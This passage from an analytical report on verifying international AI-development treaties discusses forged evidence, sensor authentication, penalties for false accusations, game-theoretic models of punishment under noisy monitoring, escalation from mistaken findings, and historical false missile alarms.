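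The main nuclear evidence against Iraq was a purchase of aluminium tubes that most agencies had misread, so the forged documents did not cause the war by themselves. Exposing them did not prevent the invasion, which began twelve days later. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) cautions that the forgeries did not show that Iraq had never sought uranium. The CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) accepted the finding of forgery but repeated an earlier warning that the reports might still point to a secret source of uranium. A verifier that exposes a forgery should return to the probability it would have assigned without that evidence, and withdraw every conclusion that depended on it.

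### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware disrupted the organisers' screens, Wi-Fi and website. It also stopped ski gates and lifts at a nearby resort. Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* describes the conflicting attributions that followed. One security company found links to Chinese groups, some press reports suggested Russian ones, and parts of the code resembled the work of Lazarus, a group widely believed to be North Korean.

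The best evidence against Lazarus came from Kaspersky, a Russian security company, on 13 February, but it had been planted. Programs built with Microsoft's tools usually contain a hidden record of the tool versions that produced them. In Olympic Destroyer's file-erasing component, this record matched a Lazarus program exactly and matched nothing else in the company's collection. But the record listed tools from the 1990s, while the component's code showed signs of a 2010 version. Someone had copied the record from a Lazarus program. The analysts also found another version of the component, apparently built almost two hours after the attack began, in which the record was genuine. They think the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to fake it.

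Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) warned five days after the attack that the mixture of resemblances might be a deliberate deception. Kaspersky published its proof on 8 March, 27 days after the attack. Kaspersky's home country is a reason for caution about its views on who was responsible, but other researchers had the same files and could check the mismatch. Official attribution took much longer. The British government publicly blamed Russia in October 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack, in a statement that CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* cites.

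Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) pointed out that mistakenly blaming North Korea could have led to sanctions or even war. An automatic trigger that accepted an exact technical match would have identified the wrong state four days after the attack, based on the evidence that looked most specific. The general similarities in the code were much weaker evidence.

Proving that evidence is false is easier than finding out who forged it. A verifier only needs to prove the forgery to cancel a response, but it has to identify the forger to punish them. The two cases probably make forgeries look easier to expose than they are, because forgeries that nobody has exposed are missing from the record. A more careful forger could have avoided the wrong weekday in the Niger documents, and current AI systems could help forgers catch many such mistakes.

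### Authenticating evidence

Both forgeries failed when someone compared them with something the forger had not controlled, which was Niger's real correspondence in one case and the rest of the program in the other. A verifier can plan for such comparisons by collecting evidence itself. If its own inspectors read the meter, copy the logs and count the chips, a forger has to deceive them on site or corrupt one of them. Inspectors can still collect planted evidence in good faith.

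A chain of custody is a record of everyone who has held a piece of evidence, from its collection to the final test, usually backed by seals. Such a record would have let outsiders check how the CIA's agent handled the Khartoum soil sample. But because it begins at collection, it cannot show how the evidence got to the place where it was found.

A sensor can sign each reading by using a secret number, called a private key, to calculate a short code for it. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, which will not fit if someone has altered the reading or produced it without the private key. If the signature also covers the time, nobody can pass off an old reading as a new one. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty uses authentication because host states, rather than the verifier, own and operate the monitoring stations. The treaty organisation pays for authenticating the data,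 which every member can see. The Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998) reproduces these provisions.

A signature shows which key signed a reading, but not that the reading was true. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake its location. They were concerned about owners hiding chips, but a thief could use the same key to make a compliant owner's chip appear to have moved. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems for features built into AI chips. For example, if American companies designed the chips in a Chinese data centre, Chinese officials would want to know whether anyone in the United States had copies of the keys.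 Baker and colleagues also consider separate monitoring devices that both sides have inspected, which would reduce this fear.

Using several sources helps only if one forger cannot deceive them all. If two sources each have a 10% chance of accepting a forgery, and their errors are independent, both will accept it 1% of the time. If both rely on the same documents, as the French and American agencies did, the chance that both accept it is still 10%. Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers: security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. These may well be independent for technical faults, since a broken meter does not affect an interview, but they are less independent against a forger. One recruited employee could file a whistleblower report, repeat it in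 an interview and send messages for a foreign agency to intercept.

A treaty should not let testimony or documents trigger an automatic penalty without physical or sensor evidence. Nearly all American intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The WMD Commission found that CIA analysts gave his stories too much weight because they fit what the analysts already believed. Doubts about him did not reach Secretary of State Colin Powell before Powell presented the case to the UN. A treaty should still allow testimony and documents as evidence, because an employee may be the only person able to reveal a training run split among many small sites.

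### Whistleblowers, tips and sensors in the reference case

Suppose an engineer who has just lost her job at the Chinese cloud provider tells the secretariat that the two weeks without records hid a secret training run, and she supplies internal emails. She may be right, she may want revenge, or someone may have given her false emails. If the secretariat thinks there is a 5% chance that she is right, that is enough for an inspection, which required about 1% in the earlier example, but not for a trade suspension, which required 33%. She could raise the probability by naming things that inspectors can check, such as where the finished model is stored. If they find it there, and its history matches the provider's chips, the finding no longer depends on her honesty.

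A tip from American intelligence would pose a different problem for the secretariat. The agency may be skilled, but its government has an interest in the result and might refuse to reveal its methods. Baker and colleagues note that third parties find national intelligence harder to verify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, a commentary that sets out the American view, reports that some states in the test-ban treaty negotiations wanted to exclude information from satellites and other national means, arguing that the few countries that had them would use them selectively. The United States insisted on including it, and the treaty allows a state to base an inspection request on such information, on data from the international network, or on both. The reference case could adopt the same rule, so that a tip could send inspectors to a site but any penalty would depend on what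 they found.

Sensor data are harder to forge, but someone can still use accurate readings to frame an innocent party. An intruder in the provider's network could run a real workload that follows the pattern of training, and a signed meter would record it correctly. A customer secretly working for a third state could rent chips and deliberately start a prohibited run. The secretariat would then have to find out who ordered the work and whether the provider had taken reasonable care, which meter readings can't show.

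An intruder might only need to delete records rather than forge them. Olympic Destroyer erased files, and similar software could destroy two weeks of a provider's records, producing the same gap as the software fault in the first section's example. A treaty that treated any gap as a violation would make it simple for outsiders to frame a site. But if gaps had no consequences, violators would delete their own records. The secretariat could require providers to send encrypted copies of their records to a second location every few minutes. A gap would then lead to an inspection, and a penalty would require evidence that the provider itself had disabled the copying.

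### Penalties for abusive accusations

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that demands a challenge inspection must supply the information behind its suspicion and must not make unfounded requests. The elected Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority of all its members. The accuser and the accused cannot take part in that decision. If the council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead. Afterwards, the council reviews whether the accuser abused its right and, if so, considers charging it some of the cost.

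The test-ban treaty reverses the default by requiring at least 30 of its council's 51 members to approve an inspection. If the council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or stops an inspection for that reason, it can charge the accuser for the preparations. It can also suspend the accuser's right to request inspections or to serve on the council.

There is no direct evidence on whether such penalties deter false accusers, because challenge inspections went unused for decades and the test-ban treaty has never entered into force. The penalties would probably do little against a determined forger, since the cost of an inspection is small for a government that hopes to cripple a rival's AI industry. In the example above, with an automatic trigger and a 10% chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed 150 units to make framing unprofitable, which is more than the forger's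 whole gain of 100. Authentication that reduced a forgery's chance of passing from 20% to below 10% would also make framing unprofitable, without a higher penalty.

A badly designed penalty threatens honest accusers more than forgers. A state that sees a 10% chance of a violation has good reason to request an inspection. If the council punished every request that turned up nothing, that state would expect a penalty 90% of the time, while a forger who had planted evidence would expect to escape. Both treaties avoid the worst of this problem by penalising abusive requests rather than mistaken ones, but a political council decides which is which, and a small state that accuses a powerful one may not trust it to be fair. A safer rule would penalise only proven, knowing fabrication and protect any accuser that submitted its evidence in good faith.

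These penalties would not apply to the automatic anomaly triggers in the Uppsala proposal, which need no accuser. A forger could plant the anomaly and stay silent, and the council would have no request to judge. To deter this, the secretariat would have to find out what caused a suspicious anomaly even after clearing the site.

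## Punishing violations when monitoring is noisy

Two governments that expect to deal with each other for years can deter cheating by threatening to stop cooperating. The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In any single round, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. Over repeated rounds, a side that cheats now can lose the later benefits of cooperation, and this loss may outweigh the immediate gain. The discount factor δ sets the weight of later rounds. At δ = 0.95, a benefit next round is worth 95% as much as the same benefit now.

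With perfect monitoring, the threat of punishment does no harm, because nobody cheats and so the threat is never carried out. If monitoring produces false alarms, the parties will sometimes punish a partner that complied.

### Price wars without cheats

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem in a cartel whose members agree to limit output to keep the price high. Each firm is tempted to sell more in secret. Firms can't see their rivals' output, only the market price, which falls when a rival overproduces but also when demand happens to fall. They therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the price falls below it, they all return to their ordinary competitive output for a fixed time, then restrict output again.

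With a suitable trigger price and a long enough price war, overproducing doesn't pay, because the extra profit is no larger than the expected loss from making a price war more likely. So no firm ever cheats, and every price war starts because demand was low. Each firm can work out that its rivals had no reason to cheat, but they all fight the price war anyway, because a firm that held back its output while the others raised theirs would only reduce its own profit. And if the firms ignored low prices whenever they believed that no one had cheated, they would always ignore them, and overproducing would pay again.

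In this model, repeated price wars are part of how a successful cartel works, though many observers had taken them as a sign that a cartel was failing. Similarly, a treaty with an automatic trigger could produce occasional mistaken suspensions even when every party complies.

A low price does not show which firm is to blame, so a price war hurts all of them. A treaty alarm, by contrast, usually points to a site in a particular state. The parties could therefore design a penalty, such as a fine, that the accused state pays to the others. If the finding is wrong, the fine transfers value between parties instead of destroying it. But the others would then gain from a false accusation, which makes framing more attractive.

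### A worked example

Suppose two states cooperate, and a period of cooperation is worth 1 more to each of them than a period of punishment. For simplicity, only one state is under suspicion. In each period, it sets off a false alarm with probability α if it complies, and an alarm with probability *d* if it cheats. After an alarm, both states suspend cooperation for *T* periods, then resume.

Let *X* be the value of the agreement at the start of a cooperative period, if both states comply. It consists of 1 for the current period plus the discounted value of what follows. Without an alarm, the next period again starts with a value of *X*. With an alarm, the states have to wait *T* periods for that value, which reduces it to δ^*T* *X*. So:

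*X* = 1 + δ[(1 − α)*X* + αδ^*T* *X*]

which rearranges to:

*X* = 1 / (1 − δ + δα(1 − δ^*T*))

A state that cheats for one period gains *g* and raises the chance of an alarm from α to *d*. An alarm costs it (1 − δ^*T*)*X* from the next period on. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if:

*g* ≤ δ(*d* − α)(1 − δ^*T*)*X*

If one period of cheating doesn't pay, no longer pattern of cheating pays either.

If δ = 0.95, *d* = 50%, α = 5% and *g* = 2, the agreement would be worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 without false alarms. If the first alarm ended cooperation permanently, it would be worth only about 10.3. That threat is stronger than necessary, because the expected loss from cheating would be 4.4 and the gain only 2. A six-period suspension is too short, because it reduces the expected loss to 1.8. Seven periods are just enough, and the agreement is then worth about 15.5, roughly 50% more than with permanent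 punishment. Even so, two states that always complied would spend about a quarter of the time in suspension, because they would cooperate for 20 periods on average before a false alarm suspended the agreement for seven.

If both states believe an alarm was false, they have a good reason to skip the suspension. Cooperation is worth 15.5 to each if it resumes at once and 10.9 if it resumes after seven periods. But if they expect to skip suspensions, the threat no longer deters cheating. An automatic trigger prevents them from skipping, but each state then loses 4.7 with every false alarm.

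### How false alarms weaken deterrence

The condition depends on *d* − α, the amount by which cheating raises the chance of punishment. A state that is often punished even when it complies has less reason to comply. False alarms also reduce *X*, so the state has less to lose when cooperation stops. In the example without false alarms, permanent punishment could deter any temptation up to 9.5. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the limit falls to 4.4. Most of this fall comes from the lower value of the agreement, since *d* − α drops only from 0.50 to 0.45.

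Putting the formula for *X* into the condition shows when any length of punishment can work:

*d* − (1 + *g*)α ≥ *g*(1 − δ)/δ

With *g* = 2, raising the false-alarm rate by one percentage point does as much damage as lowering the detection rate by three. The table changes only the false-alarm rate from the example.

| False-alarm rate per period | Shortest suspension that deters | Value of the agreement | Share of time in suspension if both comply |
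|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 periods | 20.0 | 0 |
| 1% | 5 periods | 19.2 | 5% |
| 5% | 7 periods | 15.5 | 26% |
| 10% | 15 periods | 9.9 | 60% |
| 13% | 62 periods | 5.9 | 89% |
| 14% | None | – | – |

Longer penalties can make up for noise only to a point. If a period is a year, the weekly test from the earlier example would be far too noisy, with a 41% yearly chance of a false alarm at a compliant site. If every alarm triggered the suspension, no suspension length would deter a state with *g* = 2, even if the test caught every violation, because 1 − 3 × 0.41 is less than zero.

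Raising the alarm threshold helps by making false alarms rarer. Suppose the states use the hypothetical instrument from the earlier table once per period. At the threshold with 5% false alarms and 99% detection, a three-period suspension deters violations and the agreement is worth 17.6. At the threshold with 0.1% false alarms and 81% detection, the same suspension still deters violations and the agreement is worth 19.9. In the model, it is generally better to have rare alarms, with a longer penalty if necessary. But a higher threshold helps only against noise, not against forgeries or lawful workloads that closely resemble training.

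### Noise and the ambition of a treaty

Parties can also respond to noise by asking less of each other. Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, calculated the best trigger price and length of price war for a cartel, and found that its members should generally produce more than the amount that would maximise their joint profit. This lowers their profit in normal times, but it also reduces the temptation to cheat, so they need fewer or shorter price wars to deter it. The noisier demand is, the closer their best output may be to what they would produce without an agreement. In an AI treaty, the equivalent would be a higher limit on training runs than the parties would choose if monitoring were perfect.

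Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, measure a treaty's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to cut them, and each can see whether the other complies. The discount factor is again 0.95. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut. But because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefit as cuts deepen, even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, and noisy monitoring would lower that limit.

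Downs and colleagues were replying to political scientists they call the managerial school, who had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement, and that most lapses come from unclear rules, limited capacity or events outside a government's control. On that view, automatic penalties would mostly hit states that never meant to cheat. Downs and colleagues answer that compliance is high largely because states choose treaties that require little of them.

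Downs and colleagues cite the World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced a looser trade system in 1995. Under the old rules, an accused country could veto retaliation, and members authorised it only once. Under the new rules, authorisation is automatic unless all members agree to reject it. Downs and colleagues believe that members would not have accepted deeper trade commitments without automatic authorisation. That is plausible but hard to test, because the deeper commitments and the stronger enforcement came out of the same negotiations. Authorisation also becomes automatic only after a panel has spent months judging the case, so the WTO offers little support for a penalty that follows directly from an instrument's alarm.

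### Restraint without a treaty

Rivals can also try to restrain each other without an agreement, by responding to each other's actions. Downs and Rocke (1987), in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, simulated this in an arms race. Each state starts by building weapons at the rate that is best for it individually. State A can then make a cooperative gesture by building less, but it does not know which of three kinds of rival it faces. One kind copies A's last change, another keeps building regardless of what A does, and the third cautiously answers a cooperative gesture with a smaller one.

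Downs and Rocke tested seven strategies for A against each of three kinds of rival, in a base case and in three variations that each changed one parameter, such as the benefit a state gets from more weapons. They then worked out which strategy was best for every set of probabilities that A might assign to the three kinds of rival. A strategy that does well against a reciprocating rival may be a poor choice for a government that suspects its rival will build regardless.

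Misperception limits what any of these strategies can achieve. Downs and Rocke built a bias into the simulation and noted that a larger one makes tacit bargaining "almost impossible", while a smaller one would be "historically naive". If A cuts its production from 100 missiles a year to 90 and its rival habitually overestimates A's production by 10%, the rival sees 99 and may answer with a cut of one missile. Random errors would average out over several years, but a consistent bias would not.

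If each state relies on its own estimates, one may believe its punishment is justified while the other sees an unprovoked breach. A treaty can reduce this problem by giving both sides the same monitoring data and the same rule for interpreting it, just as Green and Porter's firms all see the same price.

### A cap on wrongful punishment

The worked example tests each period separately, so false alarms continue for as long as the agreement lasts. Capitaine and colleagues avoid this by using an anytime-valid test, which they pair with permanent punishment. In their games, players agree to choose between actions at random with set probabilities, so a single action is usually not enough to establish a violation, and the test has to use the pattern of actions.

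The proof needs two conditions. If everyone complies, the chance of ever starting the punishment must stay below a limit γ. If someone departs from the agreed pattern by more than a small amount, the average time the test takes to detect it must be finite. The proof ignores smaller departures because the cheat gains little from them.

With γ = 1%, compliant players keep at least 99% of the value of cooperation. In the worked example that is at least 19.8, compared with 15.5 for repeated seven-period suspensions. But the test needs time to collect evidence, and the cheat receives 3 per period instead of 1 until it is caught. With these numbers, Capitaine and colleagues' theorem guarantees deterrence only if the test catches the cheat within about eight periods on average.

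The guaranteed detection time is much longer than that. It includes the term 10 ln(1/γ)/ε², where ε measures how far the cheat departs from the agreed pattern. If γ is 1% and the cheat acts differently about one time in ten, this term alone comes to about 4,600 periods, or more than 12 years of daily tests. This is a worst-case bound, so a real test could be much faster, but the parties would have to show that by trials.

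Capitaine and colleagues prove that the version that tests the data in separate batches will eventually punish players wrongly if the agreed actions involve chance and the test is not too lenient. If two states that always complied were tested on one batch a year, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, they would have about a 40% chance of permanent punishment within 50 years. The effect on the players' total payoff can be small, because the punishment usually comes late and they discount the future. But the researchers concede that players who care about fairness or dislike risk may prefer the capped version, and governments probably belong in that group.

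### Leniency in the laboratory

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) reports experiments on how people handle this kind of noise. At Harvard, 384 volunteers played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round, the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing, so games lasted about eight rounds on average. In the main experiments, the computer reversed each intended move with a probability of 1/8. It told players when it had reversed their own move but not when it had reversed their partner's, so a partner's defection might have been an accident.

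Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner between 3 and 8 points, depending on the experiment. The table shows the results for 8 points, the highest benefit, at three error rates.

| Error rate | Cooperation in all rounds | Cooperation right after a partner's first defection | Return to cooperation after a breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
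| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Players were more lenient when accidents were possible, and many said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was a mistake. Overall cooperation was about as common at the lower error rate as it was without errors, but clearly less common at the higher rate.

Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated which strategies people had used and simulated how much each would earn against that mix. With an error rate of 1/8 and a benefit of 8 points, a player who defected only after two defections in a row would earn 29.7 points per game. A player who answered each defection with one defection would earn 29.0. The strategy closest to a permanent automatic penalty, which stops cooperating for good after the first defection by either player, would earn 24.0, and always defecting would earn 21.0. The permanent penalty does badly because accidents are common. Two players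 who both try to cooperate have a 23% chance of at least one accidental defection in each round, and an 88% chance over eight rounds.

Leniency was worthwhile only when cooperation was valuable enough. When cooperating gave the partner just 3 points, the game had no cooperative equilibrium, meaning that no cooperative strategies could be best responses to each other, and always defecting earned the most. Leniency can also be exploited. Against someone who waits for two defections in a row, a player can alternate between defecting and cooperating and avoid punishment, apart from accidents. Hardly anyone in the experiment did this. States would have more time to find such a loophole and could use intelligence agencies to look for it.

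*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, records that a 2016 project successfully replicated the study. The general pattern is therefore fairly reliable for people in a laboratory, but treaties involve different conditions. The players could not explain an accident or ask for an inspection, which makes leniency more valuable than it would be between states that can. Also, the most a player could lose by trusting a partner in one round was 2 points, or about seven cents.

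### Agreements that may not last

The threat of punishment deters violations only if the parties expect enough future rounds. With the error rates and temptation of the worked example, no length of punishment deters once the discount factor δ falls below about 0.85. As in the experiment, δ includes the chance that the relationship ends. Suppose a period is a year, and a government thinks there is a 15% chance each year that the agreement will collapse or that one side will win the AI race. Even if the government cares as much about the future as about the present, its δ is only 0.85. It expects fewer than seven more years of cooperation, and the threat of losing them is barely strong enough to deter it.

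A known end date makes cooperation even harder to sustain. In the last period neither side has future cooperation to lose, so both cheat. Since both foresee this, the threat of punishment also fails to deter cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. A treaty with a fixed term could avoid this if the parties expected to renew it well before it expired.

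*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) models an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods and a state that can count the visits. After the last visit, the state can violate freely, so the inspector should choose the dates at random and often keep a visit in reserve. With one inspection in four periods, and a penalty as large as the gain from a violation, the chance of a visit is 20% in each of the first three periods and 40% in the last. If the inspector can commit to this random schedule in advance, the state complies as long as an inspection remains. Inspections in the model never accuse an innocent state, so it shows the benefit of commitment but not the harm commitment can do when the evidence is wrong.

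### Unequal powers

The deterrence condition has to hold for each state separately. In the worked example, a seven-period suspension is needed to deter a state that loses 1 per period while suspended. A small state that depends heavily on imported chips might lose 2 per period, and three periods would be enough to deter it when the temptation is the same. A great power with its own chip industry might lose only 0.4, and no suspension, however long, could deter it. A seven-period rule for all states would not deter the great power, and every false positive would hurt the small state for more than twice as long as deterrence required.

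Downs and colleagues report a related objection from the managerial school. Its members argued that sanctions are a suspect way to enforce treaties because they usually work best against weak countries and only major powers can impose them alone.

Powerful states can also disable the procedure. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body until, in December 2019, it could no longer hear new cases. A country that lost a case could then stop the supposedly automatic retaliation by appealing to a body that was unable to rule. A compliance lock would be harder to obstruct because the chip itself applies the penalty, but it would do little to constrain a state that could make enough chips without locks.

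### A single decisive violation

In the models so far, cheating brings a limited gain and the game continues, but some violations could end the game. Von Stengel gives the example of a state that steals nuclear material in stages, where the last theft is worth the most because it completes a bomb. A secret training run might similarly give one side a lead that makes later punishment impossible or pointless.

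Suppose a violator that escapes detection for one period gains a lasting advantage worth *W*, and one caught in time gets only the punishment. If the punishment is permanent, cheating isn't worthwhile as long as (1 − *d*)*W* is at most *X*, the value of the agreement. With a 50% detection rate, a 5% false-alarm rate and δ = 0.95, the agreement deters cheating when *W* is up to about 20, or twice *X*. Raising the detection rate to 95% increases that limit to about 205.

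Forgiveness reduces this limit because a caught violator can try again. If cooperation resumes after seven periods, the agreement with 95% detection deters violations only for prizes up to about 115. Permanent punishment deters violations for larger prizes, but it lowers the agreement's value to compliant states from 15.5 to 10.3. If the prize might be far above 205, neither rule is enough, and the parties need better detection or a way to stop the run before it finishes.

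Leniency might still be possible within a single violation. A power meter could test a large training run every day, so a verifier could wait for a second or third alarm and still act before the run ended. Gan's model suggests that the verifier would have less time to wait the longer a pause in AI development lasted.

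## How a mistaken automatic response can escalate

In the repeated games of the last section, a punishment lasts for a fixed time and then both sides return to cooperating. A real government that knows it complied may instead treat the penalty as an attack and retaliate, and the retaliation may itself break the agreement.

### From a false finding to real violations

Suppose the secretariat has wrongly concluded that the Chinese cloud provider with the missing records carried out an undeclared training run. The treaty has two automatic triggers. A finding of an undeclared run suspends the accused state's market access. A refusal to admit inspectors or report chip use also counts as a violation and brings a heavier penalty. The second rule is reasonable, since otherwise a cheat could simply close its doors. But together the two rules could produce this sequence:

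| Day | Event | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The secretariat makes the mistaken finding | The United States suspends market access for Chinese companies |
| 10 | China, whose own inquiry cleared the provider, sends the inspectors home and stops reporting chip use | American-made chips in China stop receiving new permissions for their compliance locks |
| 20 | Chinese data centres begin to shut down, and China cuts off mineral exports that the treaty protects | China loses its vote in the joint secretariat |
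| 30 | The United States, short of minerals, stops its own reports in protest | American companies lose market access in China |

After a month the secretariat has recorded four violations. Nobody has trained a secret model, so the first finding was a mistake. A review would uphold the other three, because China and the United States did break the rules. The evidence that could expose that mistake, such as the provider's staff and its backup records, is now in a country that inspectors can't enter.

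Political review could break the chain of penalties and retaliation that a false alarm sets off. Suppose a punished state retaliates with a breach 80% of the time. If officials leave half of those breaches unpunished, each penalty has a 40% chance of leading to another, and one false alarm produces an average of 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7, penalties, including the first. If an automatic trigger punishes every breach, the average is 1/(1 − 0.8), or five.

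An innocent state also has more reason than a guilty one to see a penalty as hostile, because it knows it did nothing wrong and must decide whether the verifier made a mistake or someone framed it. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 1% chance each year that a rival would successfully frame a Chinese site. If the yearly false-alarm rate is 5%, they should put the chance of framing after a false finding at about 17%. If the rate is 0.1%, they should put it at about 91%. A more accurate instrument produces fewer false findings, but it gives an innocent state more reason to suspect framing when one occurs.

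### Errors that both sides can see

In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (2024), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky study how such spirals start and end. They use "mistrust" for uncertainty about what a rival wants, "misperception" for an imperfect view of what the rival did, and "misunderstanding" for uncertainty about what the rival has seen.

In one model, two players each choose between a peaceful and a hostile action. A normal player prefers to match the other's action, while a bad player is always hostile. In each round, one player moves first and the other responds to a signal of that move. They swap roles in the next round. A peaceful move looks hostile with probability π, while a hostile move always looks hostile, so a player whose move looks peaceful must be normal.

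Let mutual peace be worth 1 to a normal player, mutual conflict 0, and hostility towards a peaceful opponent 0.5. Being peaceful towards a hostile opponent costs *l*. When a hostile signal would provoke a hostile reply, a normal first mover acts peacefully only if it thinks the chance that its opponent is bad is below:

(1 − π(1 + *l*)) / (1 − π(1 + *l*) + *l*)

With *l* = 1 and π = 5%, the limit is 47%. Suppose both players are normal, each initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is bad, and the second player misreads the first player's opening move as hostile. By Bayes' rule, the second player now thinks the chance that the first is bad is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 69%. The second player responds with hostility and is hostile again when it moves first in the second round.

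The outcome depends on who saw the false signal. If only the second player saw it, the first player meets hostility in the second round without knowing why. The second player might be bad, might have misread the opening move, or might have made a peaceful move that the first player misread. Allowing for both possible errors, the first player's suspicion that the second is bad rises to 53%, which is above the limit, so it turns hostile too. The second player expected this, so neither tries peace again, although both want it.

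If both players saw the false signal, the first player expects hostility in the second round whether its opponent is normal or bad. It therefore learns nothing from the hostility, and its suspicion stays at 10%. In the third round it acts peacefully, and 95% of the time the second player sees this correctly and learns that its opponent is normal. Later errors can cause further short conflicts, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two normal players eventually settle into peace.

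They also study players who remember only the latest signal, like governments whose officials have forgotten how a quarrel began. These players fall into conflict after an error but try peace again at regular intervals, because the longer it has been since the last attempt, the more likely an old accident caused the conflict. With the numbers above, they try every three rounds. If the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, they try only every 12 rounds, because a hostile signal is stronger evidence against the opponent. As a result, the share of time in conflict falls only from about 10% to about 6%.

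In this simplified model, players care only about the current round, and their errors are independent from one round to the next. But errors in AI monitoring would often recur, so the accused state's lawful behaviour could keep looking like a violation. Sharing the readings would not restore trust until someone found the cause of the error.

### What the secretariat should publish

A treaty should therefore ensure that each government knows what the other has seen. When the secretariat reaches a finding, it should give both governments the same readings, the test it applied and the margin by which the site failed. If it later withdraws the finding, it should tell both at the same time. Each government should also know that the other has received this information. Governments lose this shared knowledge if an agreement lets a state act on secret intelligence, as the dispute over Russia's 9M729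 missile showed when Washington withheld its evidence from Moscow.

Both governments can share this knowledge without publishing it. Full publication lets outside scientists find mistakes, but it may expose commercial secrets and may make it harder for a government that has defended a finding in public to back down. One compromise is to give the parties everything and publish a summary.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that reducing misunderstanding may be among the most important things international organisations do. They caution that reducing errors without also reducing mistrust may achieve little, because the remaining errors cause longer conflicts.

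### False warnings of missile attack

Military warning systems have produced false alarms under much greater time pressure than any treaty body would face. A missile from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine could have taken much less. After a false warning of a submarine launch off Oregon, William Odom, a White House military aide, wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*.

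Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the American missile warning system after a run of false alarms. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they counted 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 at which duty officers evaluated possible threats to North America. Only four led to a second stage that brought in more senior officers, and none reached the third, which would have included the president. The causes of those four were a falling rocket body, test data in the live computer system, an unusual signal from a real Soviet exercise, and a faulty chip.

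On 9 November 1979, someone accidentally fed test data simulating a mass attack into the computers of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, and its screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's memo on the incident for President Carter. Within a minute, officers noticed that satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. They judged the warning false in under six minutes. By then air defence planes had taken off, and so had the airborne command post meant for the president, but no nuclear-armed aircraft had moved.

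On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip began putting 2s where NORAD's messages to other command posts should have shown zeros. The US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to the president, records that the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, told crews to start their engines less than two minutes after the first false display. Officers suspected an error from the start because the sensors themselves showed nothing. The Pentagon's duty officer still called a second-stage conference, partly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the conference required the Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for flight, and the plane took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

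Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the error, a software change meant to catch it failed, and crews started their engines again. Until then, the Strategic Air Command's duty officer had orders to alert the bombers on any sign of attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, the officer had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting them.

The best-known Soviet case is less well documented. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, later said that satellite warnings indicated five American missile launches on 26 September 1983. He judged the warning false because he expected a real first strike to use far more missiles and because ground radars did not confirm the launches. The usual explanation for the false alarm is sunlight reflecting off clouds. The timing was dangerous because Soviet leaders already feared a surprise attack. In 1981, KGB chairman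 Yuri Andropov had made detecting preparations for a nuclear strike the agency's main objective, in a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018).

False warnings also affected relations between the American and Soviet governments. After the 1979 incident the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Washington. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, a senior State Department adviser considered the phrase "inaccurate and unacceptable" in the reply gratuitously insulting. In June 1980 the Defense Department memo recommended fixing the system "with a minimum of publicity". Keeping quiet may have limited embarrassment, but it left Moscow less able to tell an American computer fault from a threatening move.

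Missile warning systems and treaty triggers both look for rare events, so most alarms are false, and both start some steps under rules set in advance. But officials learn that a missile warning was false within half an hour, when no missiles arrive, and no comparable event would clear the cloud provider. A trade penalty also takes something from the other side, unlike starting a bomber's engines. Treaty officials have far more time to decide, so they lack the main excuse for acting on the first signal.

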